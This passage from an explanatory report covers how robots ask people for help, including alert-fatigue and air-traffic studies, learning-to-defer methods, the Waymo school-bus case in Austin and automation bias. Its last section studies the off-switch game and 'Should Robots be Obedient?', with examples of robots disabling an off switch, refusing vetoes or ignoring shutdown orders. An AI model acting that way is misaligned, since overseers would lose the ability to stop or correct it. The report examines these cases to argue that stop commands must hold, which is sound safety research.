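| 80 or more | 16.0 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 63.8 | 15.6 |

In intensive care, the typical response became much slower after many alarms. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed and was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the number of very long delays grew. An average response time could therefore hide the most serious effect for a robot that needs help urgently.

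These results fit alert fatigue but do not establish it. The sample was too small for the researchers to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill the child was. A child whose monitor goes off constantly may also need more care, which leaves the nurse with less time. Or the nurse may know from experience that a sensor keeps slipping off that child, and so reasonably respond more slowly. The group with the most alarms had only 27 measured responses in intensive care, and its modelled response times did not differ significantly from those of the middle group.

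A follow-up study suggests that nurses respond selectively to alarms rather than simply stop listening. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of the shift. Bonafide and his co-authors concluded that nurses were probably using rules of thumb to judge which alarms were life-threatening, and that long-term exposure to needless alarms might matter more than recent exposure. If so, an afternoon-long robot trial could miss most of the effect.

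*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerting, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some hospitals, staff even disabled or avoided alarms deliberately because earlier experience with them had exhausted the nurses. Similarly, one volunteer set a robot's temperature limit very high so that it wouldn't bother her again.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at clinics in and around New York. The clinicians had received almost 1.3 million written reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 written warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

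The researchers compared two explanations for alert fatigue. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert as they get used to it.

With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them, after adjustment for other factors. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the clinician had already received the same reminder about the same patient that year. For every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats, acceptance was 10% lower. Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits made a detectable difference. The burden seemed to come more from the alerts and the complexity of each visit than from the total amount of work.

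Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of the six newly introduced reminders they followed, which was for flu vaccinations. Clinicians probably accepted it less often later in the season because many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule the effect out, and the researchers cite an earlier trial in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a study fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

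Because the main analysis compares clinicians' average rates, it cannot show that a particular doctor would accept more reminders after receiving fewer. Contrary to the main result, clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of attention, because a doctor may read a reminder carefully and have a good reason to dismiss it. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient that year. Some may have stopped reading, but others may have reached the same correct decision again.

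### Why air traffic controllers still respond

False alarms do not always produce a cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, studied 495 alerts that warned US controllers that two aircraft might come too close. They used records of the aircraft's tracks to work out which alerts were false and whether the controller had changed an aircraft's course. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

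Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that controllers at the centres with the highest false-alert rates missed more true alerts or responded to them later. Both would be expected if false alerts had taught controllers to ignore the system. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but there was no sign that these were true ones. Controllers had often dealt with a conflict before the alert appeared.

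A low response rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, many of which were very brief. Wickens and colleagues could distinguish justified non-responses from neglect because they knew what the aircraft had done.

Their evidence also has limits. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a companion paper, reports that the data came from five facilities, which is a small number for detecting a link between a facility's false-alert rate and its controllers' behaviour. The controllers had also chosen and trained for a job in which a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people.

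The most likely explanation for the difference from the hospital is that controllers could check an alert against the radar picture in front of them. A nurse outside the room received a text message with the room number and the word "monitor", and couldn't tell from it what was wrong. Controllers also received fewer false alerts relative to true ones. They complied less with alerts when two aircraft's paths were harder to visualise, even though they then relied more on the system to warn them.

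### What carries over to robots

A bedside monitor keeps working if nobody responds, and a nurse who ignores a needless alarm saves time. A robot that asks for help, however, usually stops until it gets an answer. Ignoring it may leave a delivery undone or a corridor blocked, so a tired helper has a reason to give some reply. Alert fatigue may then reduce the accuracy of answers (η) more than their availability (α), because the helper responds promptly but barely looks at the question.

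In the base-rate example, suppose that the robot shows its best guess and asks the helper to approve or correct it. The guess is right in 91 of every 100 requests, so a helper who approves everything without looking is correct 91% of the time but prevents none of the nine failures. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, would make this habit easier to fall into. A company would notice the problem if it counted how often its supervisors corrected wrong guesses, but might miss it if it judged them only by overall accuracy or speed.

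People also get less feedback from robot requests than from alarms. A nurse who responds to an alarm can usually see whether it mattered, but someone who answers a robot's question seldom finds out what the robot would have done without an answer. This could slow the learning behind the cry-wolf effect, but it could also make distrust harder to correct, since the helper may never discover that answering a seemingly silly question prevented an accident.

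The number of requests also matters. Eighty alarms in two hours is one every 90 seconds. An office worker is unlikely to get requests from passing robots nearly that often, but a supervisor of twenty robots would if each robot asked a needless question every half hour. Results from intensive care may therefore be more relevant to remote supervisors than to bystanders.

Direct evidence about robots is more limited, and it only partly supports this explanation. In the virtual office study, frequent requests put people off only when they were busy, which looks more like the combined effect of frequent requests and overload than a general weariness of requests. CoBot's longer waits at the lift after the first weeks could reflect fading novelty rather than fatigue.

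Robots have some advantages over hospital monitors. A robot that asks where a parcel goes can store the answer and avoid asking again, and repetition was associated with low acceptance in the clinics. It can also say what it is unsure about and show a picture of the scene, which gives a remote helper some of the information that controllers get from radar. Neither measure will help much if the robot's threshold for asking still produces ten unnecessary requests for every necessary one.

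### Deferring to a person who tires

A robot could also keep track of how much it has already asked of someone. This idea comes from research on learning to defer, in which a computer learns when to decide a case itself and when to pass it to a person. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) introduced FALCON, a method for experts whose accuracy changes during a session. Earlier methods had assumed that an expert's reliability stayed the same throughout the day.

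FALCON keeps a count, n, of the cases the person has answered. It starts at 0 and changes after each case:

- n increases by 1 if the person answers.
- n stays the same if the machine answers.

The person's accuracy depends on this count. It first rises, as the person warms up, and then falls. If P is the count at which accuracy peaks, the two stages are:

up to P: accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / P)²

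after P: accuracy = floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − M)))

Here "start", "peak" and "floor" are the initial, highest and lowest levels of accuracy. M is the count at which the person has lost half the difference between peak and floor, and k sets how steep the fall is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' example curves, accuracy starts at 80%, peaks at 90% and falls towards 60%. For a session of 100 cases, that curve gives these values:

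| Cases the person has answered | Accuracy on the next |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 86% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 70 | 64% |
| 80 | 61% |

A system that doesn't account for fatigue would defer to the person whenever their usual accuracy is higher than its own. With this curve, that rule fails late in the session. If the machine has a 70% chance of getting a hard case right, deferring improves the odds of a correct answer after the person has given 50 answers but worsens them after 70.

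Asking can be a mistake even when the person is still more accurate than the machine. Suppose the person has answered 50 cases and has an 86.4% chance of getting the next one right, while the machine has an 85% chance. Asking the person gains 1.4 percentage points on this case but makes them slightly less accurate on later ones. If three harder cases follow and the person has to answer them all, the chances of a correct answer on those three fall by a combined 2.4 points. Over the four cases, the system would do better to decide this one itself.

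FALCON learns to make this trade-off by reinforcement learning, trying many sequences of decisions and favouring those that earn more reward. It receives a reward for each correct answer, whether the person or the machine gave it. The designer sets a minimum and maximum share of cases that go to the person, and training penalizes the system for going outside that range. With limits of 55% and 65%, for example, the machine handles about 40% of cases.

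In tests on four sets of images, including medical ones, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the person the same share of the work. It also handled fatigue curves that were not used in its training. But the fatigue was simulated. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of the curve from psychological research, and a program, rather than a tired person, made mistakes at the rate given by the curve. The results show that a system can take advantage of a fatigue pattern like this if it exists, but they do not show how much real helpers would benefit.

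The simulation also leaves out much of what the alarm studies suggest is important. It counts needed and needless questions equally, so it models tiredness from answering but not distrust. It ignores the difficulty of each question and the person's other work. Mackworth found that a break could restore people's performance, but in the simulation accuracy never recovers within a session, so a robot using this model would have no reason to give its helper a rest.

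*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) later replaced the fixed curve with an estimate of the expert's current reliability, based on whether their recent answers were correct. In principle, the system can track someone who tires before lunch and recovers afterwards. It was consistently more accurate than a standard method that ignored time, on tasks that included classifying photographs and diagnosing chest X-rays.

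Mou and colleagues also made the simulation more realistic for the photographs by copying the rise and fall in accuracy of real people who had labelled images for an earlier project. Nine of those people had passed the project's attention checks, yet their accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These cases show that attention checks can miss a decline, but not how often they do, since some large drops will occur by chance in a big group. The experts were still simulated, and no real person's workload changed in response to the system's decisions.

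Their method requires data on whether the expert's answers were right, which is available only for cases that the system deferred to the expert and somebody later checked. When the system stops deferring, it keeps the last result it recorded, so after a run of mistakes it may continue to treat a rested expert as tired. This problem is harder for a robot in a corridor or a kitchen, because it often asks for help when it has no other way to find out the correct answer.

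## Why people give robots wrong answers

Someone who has time to help a robot and is paying attention can still give it a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, asked a remote assistant about a school bus, received a wrong answer and drove past the bus while children were boarding.

### The school bus in Austin

According to the NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of an undivided street with two through lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its two stop arms, the signs that swing out from the side of a bus to halt traffic. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

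The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle went by, the assistant replied "No". The car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

The NTSB has not yet given a probable cause, so the headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings. According to the article, Austin's schools had reported thousands of stop-arm violations that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers.

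The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The NTSB has since added another Austin case, from 25 March (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*). In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, began to examine whether a software fix from late 2025 had worked. Most of the recorded incidents came after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. Waymo told reporters that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*).

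Remote assistants may not have played a part in the other incidents. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes a fault that can occur without human error. A car would stop for a school bus, calculate that it might be in the bus's way, and drive on to clear the road. The fault began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the car predicted other road users' behavior. In the 12 January case, however, a person gave the car false information just before it moved.

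### Possible reasons for the wrong answer

The NTSB found that the answer was wrong, because the stop arms were still extended when the car went past. Its preliminary report does not explain why the assistant gave that answer. It has no information on what the assistant saw, how long the reply took, how many other requests came in that morning or what the assistant had learned about school buses.

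A remote assistant depends on what the vehicle's cameras send, and those images may have left something out. The lights on a school bus flash, so a still image could show them unlit. Three vehicles also drove between the Waymo car and the bus and might have briefly hidden the stop arms. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has been running tests with the school district to learn more about stop-arm lighting patterns, but the tests don't show what was on the assistant's screen.

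The question was ambiguous because it asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, and a "No" could deny either. "Active signals" might also mean the red lights, the stop arms or both. A person who could see the bus but couldn't make out its lights could not accurately answer yes or no. The interface may have offered other choices, such as "can't tell", but the NTSB mentions only the prompt and the reply.

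A helper may also see everything but not understand it. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its inquiry into seven self-driving vehicle companies, raises the question of whether the assistant held a US driving licence but offers no evidence either way. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines with Philippine licences, but this one was in Michigan, so unfamiliarity with foreign roads is a less likely explanation. In a letter to Markey's office (2026), Waymo said that assistants must pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, and that they practise on recordings of real events.

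Haste is another possible cause. Waymo's letter gives the average time from request to answer as "a matter of seconds", and the company assesses assistants on both correctness and handling time. Being timed gives assistants a reason to answer before checking carefully. However, Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake, which is a strong reason to be careful. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, but without the number of requests, this gives little indication of how busy they are. Fatigue can also cause errors, but there is no public information about this assistant's shift.

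Automation bias is an unlikely explanation for this answer, because an assistant who leaned towards what the question seemed to suggest would have said "Yes". The screen may have shown a different guess, but the NTSB does not mention one. The other drivers may have misled the assistant more than the car did. Four had passed the bus by the time the assistant replied, and anyone who saw them might have concluded that there was no need to stop.

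Finally, an answer can be right for the image the person saw but wrong by the time it reaches the robot. In an example from Waymo's letter, an assistant suggested a path and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Senator Markey's office suggested that a slow connection might also have given the assistant outdated information in the Austin case. Waymo's median transmission delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds each way. A car travelling at the street's 35 mph limit covers about 2.3 metres in that time, but 47 metres if a person takes three seconds to reply. Human thinking time is therefore usually a larger cause of out-of-date answers than transmission delay.

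It probably doesn't explain what happened in Austin. According to the NTSB, the car had already stopped for the bus when it asked, and the stop arms were still out when it drove off. The right answer was "Yes" throughout, unless the picture was taken before the bus turned on its signals.

### How the question changes the answer

Some of these errors are partly the robot's doing, because its designers choose what to tell the helper. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso (2009), in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses*, took up this problem while the CoBot group was starting to rely on office workers and passers-by. Such people don't follow the robot's work and may not understand what it is asking. In this and later research, the three compared four things that a robot can include in a question:

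- the context, meaning what is around the robot
- its own guess
- how uncertain it is about that guess
- information about the sensors behind the guess.

They tried different combinations on people who were helping a toy robot recognise the shapes of building blocks, and then on people telling a full-sized mobile robot where it was. A hidden experimenter controlled both robots. Specialists in human-robot interaction had predicted which combination would work best, but people answered more accurately with a different one, which was the same for both robots. Expert intuition evidently can't replace testing questions on the people who will answer them.

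*Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* measured how much a helper's success depends on what they already know. In an online game, 62 people played the robot and wrote requests for help. Another 178 read the requests and tried to drive the robot to a hidden goal, connect two of its parts, fetch an object from somewhere in a building, or find the robot and repair it. Some had relevant reference information, such as labels on the parts or a list of which key moved the robot in which direction, while others received the same request without it.

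Of the 321 requests that went to both groups, informed helpers succeeded with 76.9% and uninformed helpers with 60.1%. The gap was widest when helpers had to connect two parts. The parts had invented names, such as "Vornak" and "Torvin", so nobody could tell from a name alone which part it meant. The table shows each group's success rate for each way of describing the parts.

| The request gave | Number of requests | Informed helpers | Uninformed helpers |
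|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 19 | 88.9% | 7.3% |
| Names and visible features, such as colour and shape | 43 | 93.6% | 57.9% |
| Visible features only | 43 | 85.7% | 68.8% |

Some of the people who wrote the requests used bare names even though they knew their readers might not have the labels. An engineer who writes a robot's messages could just as easily overestimate what the reader knows. A helper who has never heard of a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) needs to read "the black cylinder on top".

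Adding a description may not have caused the improvement. Writers chose their own wording, and those who described colours and shapes may have written clearer requests in other ways. The difference between the two groups was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared each person's overall success rate rather than individual requests. Finally, nobody could ask a follow-up question, whereas a puzzled helper in a real building could ask "Which one is the Vornak?" if the robot could reply.

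Using language models to write the requests did not remove the gap between informed and uninformed helpers. The researchers had three models write 24 requests and gave them to 70 people. Informed helpers succeeded in 73.9% of attempts and uninformed helpers in 57.5%. No single wording was best for everyone, either. When the researchers chose existing requests by how much task information they contained, the selected requests worked for 87.5% of informed helpers and 25% of uninformed ones. Choosing them by the predicted success of a typical helper gave 62.5% for both. Each method selected only eight requests, so the exact percentages matter less than the trade-off between the two groups. A robot that knows whether it is addressing a technician or a visitor could avoid this trade-off by changing the wording to suit the listener.

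The form of the reply also matters. A robot can ask for a yes or no, or offer a choice, as KnowNo does with its two bowls. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) favours a choice of candidate actions because it lets the person resolve the exact problem, whereas a yes or no may lead to further difficulties. In Austin, the choices could have been "not a school bus", "school bus, no lights or stop arm", "school bus, lights flashing or stop arm out" and "can't tell". An assistant could still have picked the wrong one, but the reply would have shown whether they had mistaken the bus for another vehicle or missed its lights. An unsure assistant could have chosen "can't tell" instead of guessing.

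Research on when a robot should ask for help often leaves these effects out. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), AI models diagnose a robot's failure and can ask one question before committing to a repair. A script answers in place of a person, and its reply is the same however the model words the question. This makes the decision to ask easier to study, but models aren't penalized for asking confusing questions.

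### When a robot shows its own guess

A robot can make its question much easier to answer by including a guess, such as "I think I'm on the third floor, outside the kitchen. Is that right?" The guess shows the helper what kind of answer the robot needs and how precise it should be. If the guess is right, the helper only has to confirm it, but people also confirm wrong guesses.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that automation bias affects experts and beginners, whether they work alone or in groups, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They linked the bias to attention. When a machine offers an answer, people put less effort into examining the evidence themselves, especially if they have other work to do. On this account, a remote assistant can look at a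 picture and still miss details that contradict the robot's suggestion.

A simple calculation shows how the same display can help and mislead. Suppose that a helper working alone gives the right answer 80% of the time. When the helper sees the robot's guess, they accept it without looking in 30% of cases and judge the rest as well as before. If the guess is right, their accuracy rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 86%. If it is wrong, accuracy falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. The overall effect depends on how good the guesses are:

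| | No guess shown | Guesses 90% right | Guesses 60% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper's overall accuracy | 80% | 83% | 74% |
| Helper's accuracy when the robot's guess is wrong | 80% | 56% | 56% |

When the robot's guesses are good, showing them raises the helper's average accuracy but lowers it in the cases where the robot most needs correcting. The calculation leaves out that a guess can sharpen the helper's judgment, for instance by showing which part of the picture to examine. If seeing the guess raised the helper's accuracy from 80% to 90% whenever they examined the picture, they would correct 63% of the wrong guesses, which is still fewer than if they saw no guess.

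However, robots may be less persuasive than people. Mississippi State University's *Robot inquisition keeps witnesses on the right track* describes an experiment in which Cindy Bethel's team showed 100 people a slide show of a theft. An interviewer then questioned them, and some of the questions mentioned objects that had not been in the scene. When a person asked these misleading questions, the accuracy of the witnesses' recall dropped by 40%. The same questions did less harm when a small humanoid robot asked them. But the experiment tested memory, and the robot wasn't presenting its own assessment of something the witness could see. People might doubt a small robot's account of a crime and still trust a car's assessment of the road.

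A later review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012), examined 74 studies with a focus on healthcare. It lists things that may reduce the bias, including up-to-date confidence levels, giving people information instead of a recommendation, and training, which Parasuraman and Manzey had thought ineffective. A robot could give information by showing the camera image with a box around the stop arm and asking what the object is, without suggesting an answer. It could also ask for the helper's answer before revealing its own guess, although that takes longer.

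### Helpers get the hard cases

A robot that asks only when it is unsure sends people cases that may also be hard for them. For example, a robot might have to judge 1,000 scenes, of which 900 are clear and 100 are unclear because of glare, rain or something in the way. The robot guesses correctly in 99% of the clear scenes and 60% of the unclear ones. A person looking at the same pictures is right in 98% of the clear scenes and 75% of the unclear ones. This person would score 95.7% if tested on all 1,000 scenes, but the robot asks only about the 100 unclear ones, where the person's accuracy is 75%.

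A designer who set η at 95.7% would expect a request to raise the chance of a correct decision from 60% to almost 96%, but the chance actually rises only to 75%. Asking is still worthwhile in this example if the request is only a small burden, but it brings less than half the expected benefit.

How far a person's accuracy falls depends on why the robot is unsure. Glare on a camera also affects a remote assistant who relies on the same image. An unfamiliar object, such as a sofa in the road, may be obvious to any adult even when the software can't identify it. A bystander can also walk round an obstacle or look from a different angle. The same person could therefore be very accurate on one robot's requests and poor on another's, so their accuracy has to be measured on the requests they will actually receive.

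*Asking Easy Questions* applies a similar idea to robots that learn what a person wants by asking them to compare options. Earlier methods chose the question whose answer the robot was least sure of, without considering whether the person would find it hard. The alternative is to choose by information gain, which is

the robot's uncertainty about the reply − the uncertainty that would remain in the reply if the robot already knew the truth

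The second term is large when the person is likely to make mistakes. Both terms are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose that the robot considers yes and no equally likely and the helper answers correctly 70% of the time. The reply gives the robot 1 − 0.88 = 0.12 bits. Now suppose that the robot is already 80% sure of the answer to another question, which the helper answers correctly 95% of the time. That reply gives it 0.78 − 0.29 = 0.49 bits, about four times as much, although the robot was less uncertain before asking. In simulations and a user study, robots that chose questions by information gain asked easier ones and learned faster. A robot stuck in front of a bus can't switch to an easier question about something else, but it may be able to ask an easier question about the bus, such as whether a red sign is sticking out of the bus's side.

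A Waymo car asks for help in ambiguous situations and keeps working on the problem while it waits. In its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo wrote that the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests itself before an assistant answers. The requests that assistants do answer are probably harder on average, since they include those the car could not resolve in time. Some will still be easy, because the car also asks for help when it could proceed with confidence, and an assistant may reply before the car has finished.

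Average accuracy over all requests can hide poor performance on the hard ones. Waymo's assistants handle requests ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. If 95% of requests were routine, and assistants answered 99.5% of those correctly but only 80% of the difficult ones, their overall accuracy would be 98.5%. The difficult 5% would still account for about two-thirds of the mistakes. A useful audit would therefore report accuracy separately for each type of request.

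It would also need a reliable way to find the correct answer. Waymo reviews samples of its assistants' work, and Tesla's letter to the senator describes random audits in which senior staff judge whether an assistant took the right action. A reviewer who sees only the assistant's recording may make the same mistake, especially if the recording doesn't show the stop arm. In Austin the bus had its own cameras to catch drivers who fail to stop, but most robots' questions are about things that nobody else is filming.

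For each model that diagnoses failures, *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* reports three measures that would also suit human helpers: accuracy on the cases the model answered, the share of cases it answered, and accuracy when every refusal counts as an error. For a person, the first two correspond to η and α. On the third measure, a helper who answers half of the requests and gets 98% of those right scores 49%, the same as one who answers them all and is right 49% of the time, although the two need different support.

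None of these figures is public for robotaxis. Waymo says in its letter that it measures correctness, but the letter does not include the results. All seven companies in Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry refused to disclose how often remote assistants help their vehicles. The Austin case is one confirmed wrong answer out of an unknown number of requests, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate how often its assistants are wrong.

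## When a robot should doubt the answer it gets

A robot that always follows people's answers will repeat their mistakes, including some it would have avoided by acting on its own estimate. But if it overrides people when its own estimate is wrong, they can't correct it. Decision theory offers a way to work out when the robot should follow a person's answer.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a game between one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action, and U is what that action would be worth to the person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot moves first and has three options:

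- It can act at once, which yields U. This covers any way of bypassing the person, such as disabling the off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then lets it go ahead, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.

The robot's only goal is to produce as much value for the person as possible, so it gains nothing from merely staying switched on.

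A person who always judges rightly allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. A robot that doesn't wait has to choose without knowing which is larger, so it can only go by the average. If E stands for an average weighted by probability, then

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative.

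Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A perfect judge would allow the good action and block the bad one, replacing the −20 with 0, so waiting for the judge's answer has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose that the person judges correctly with probability η, whether the action is good or bad. The expected value of deferring is

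0.8 × η × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − η) × 20 = 12η − 4

This exceeds 4, the value of acting alone, only if η is more than two thirds. Deferring is worth 6.8 if the helper is right 90% of the time, but only 2 if the helper tosses a coin. If we also subtract 1 point per request for the helper's time and annoyance, η has to exceed 75%.

The required accuracy rises with the robot's confidence that the action is good, and falls as the possible harm grows:

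| Probability of harm | Size of harm | Value of acting alone | Deferring pays if η exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | 4 | 67% |
| 5% | −20 | 8.5 | 90% |
| 20% | −40 | 0 | 50% |

Overall accuracy can mislead, because people may be better at recognising good actions than bad ones. In the original example, someone who approves everything without looking is right 80% of the time, well above two thirds, but deferring to them is worth 4, the same as not asking. A cautious person who stops every harmful action is useful even if they also stop almost half of the good ones.

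Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. They assumed that the robot's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and derived this formula:

advantage of deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S measures how strongly the person's decision responds to U, and C is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they came at random. The robot does better by deferring when the first term is larger. This requires that the robot be uncertain and that the person's decisions track what is good for them. The paper's counterexample is a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the child is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

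In simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty about what the customer wanted. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from, so designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible. In the game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with another source might do better to block the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

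### The case for disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended the argument to a robot that receives a series of orders. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't help achieve it. A blindly obedient robot carries out every order. An alternative robot uses all the orders so far to estimate how much the person cares about each feature of an outcome, then takes the action that scores best on that estimate.

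Milli and colleagues proved that if the second robot's assumptions are correct, its expected reward is at least as high as the obedient robot's in every round. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the person never errs. A long record of orders can reveal a slip. If someone has ordered decaf every evening for a month and then orders espresso, they may have pressed the wrong button. The robot can do better than the obedient one only by sometimes disobeying. In the long run it gains most with the people who make the most mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them because their orders are less reliable evidence.

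The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might want. Milli and colleagues simulated robots with wrong models, choosing among ten possible actions. A robot whose model left out features that mattered to the person obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Adding irrelevant features to the model did much less harm. It made the robot more obedient, and the robot still did better than a blindly obedient one.

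For example, a hospital robot might assume that people want only fast journeys and a full battery. A nurse tells it to take a longer corridor at night so that it won't wake patients. The longer route is worse for both speed and battery charge, so the robot would treat a sensible order as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues proposed a check for this problem. The robot obeys every order during a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulations. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if it had received only that order. With an adequate model and their preferred method of estimation, some set of preferences will nearly always explain a single order, so the robot's choice should match the order. Frequent mismatches suggest that the model is missing something, and the robot then keeps obeying. In the simulations, this protected robots whose models lacked relevant features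 without holding back the others. The check can't detect a preference that never came up during the trial period, such as quiet at night if all ten orders came in the morning. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should for now "err on the side of obedience".

### Why a stop command is different

A robot that discounts people's answers because people make mistakes may also discount a correct instruction to stop. Suppose the robot in the worked example puts the probability of harm at 2% when it is really 20%. This overconfidence leads it both to choose a dangerous plan and to refuse to let anyone veto it. It calculates that deferring is worthwhile only if the person is more than 96% accurate, so it would bypass somebody who is right 90% of the time, even though that person's judgment would have raised the true expected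 value from 4 to 6.8.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a starker example. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in its scoring, so that it counts the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, and it ignores an order to shut down because carrying on always scores higher under its faulty scoring. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is harmful. These cases lower the average score across all cases by 2.5 points, which is more than the other cases can add.

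If engineers hard-code the robot to shut down when told, the person can get an expected value of 0.9. But this fails if the robot can reach its goal by a route where nobody can tell it to shut down. Carey also considered giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, but this made even the correctly programmed robot shut down instead of working.

These results are a reason to handle factual answers and stop commands separately. A robot can treat an answer such as "This is the third floor" as evidence and weigh it against a map and a ceiling marker. A stop command is a decision by someone entitled to make it, and people need it most when the robot's own assessment is wrong. If the robot obeys only the stop commands it agrees with, people can't rely on being able to stop it. A needless stop often causes only a delay, whereas a wrongful refusal may injure somebody.

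A robot that obeys only because it is trying to learn what people want does not provide this protection. *Human Control* (2023) proves that such a robot will shut down as it should if four conditions hold. One is that the person never requests a needless shutdown, which is the perfect-helper assumption again. A nervous passenger who stopped the robot for no reason would violate it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that a penalty for disobedience can't express an absolute duty to stop, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward for the task. The duty has to rank above every other goal instead. *The Law of Stop* also calls for outside safeguards that don't rely on the machine's cooperation, which for a robot could include a switch that cuts power to its motors.

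Obeying every shout of "stop" from anyone would create other dangers. A stranger could strand a car on a railway crossing, and a car that braked to a halt in a fast lane could cause a crash. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the problem relative to particular circumstances, because the desirable response to a shutdown request may depend on them. A car told to stop on a motorway could choose to pull onto the shoulder first, but it would still have to stop.

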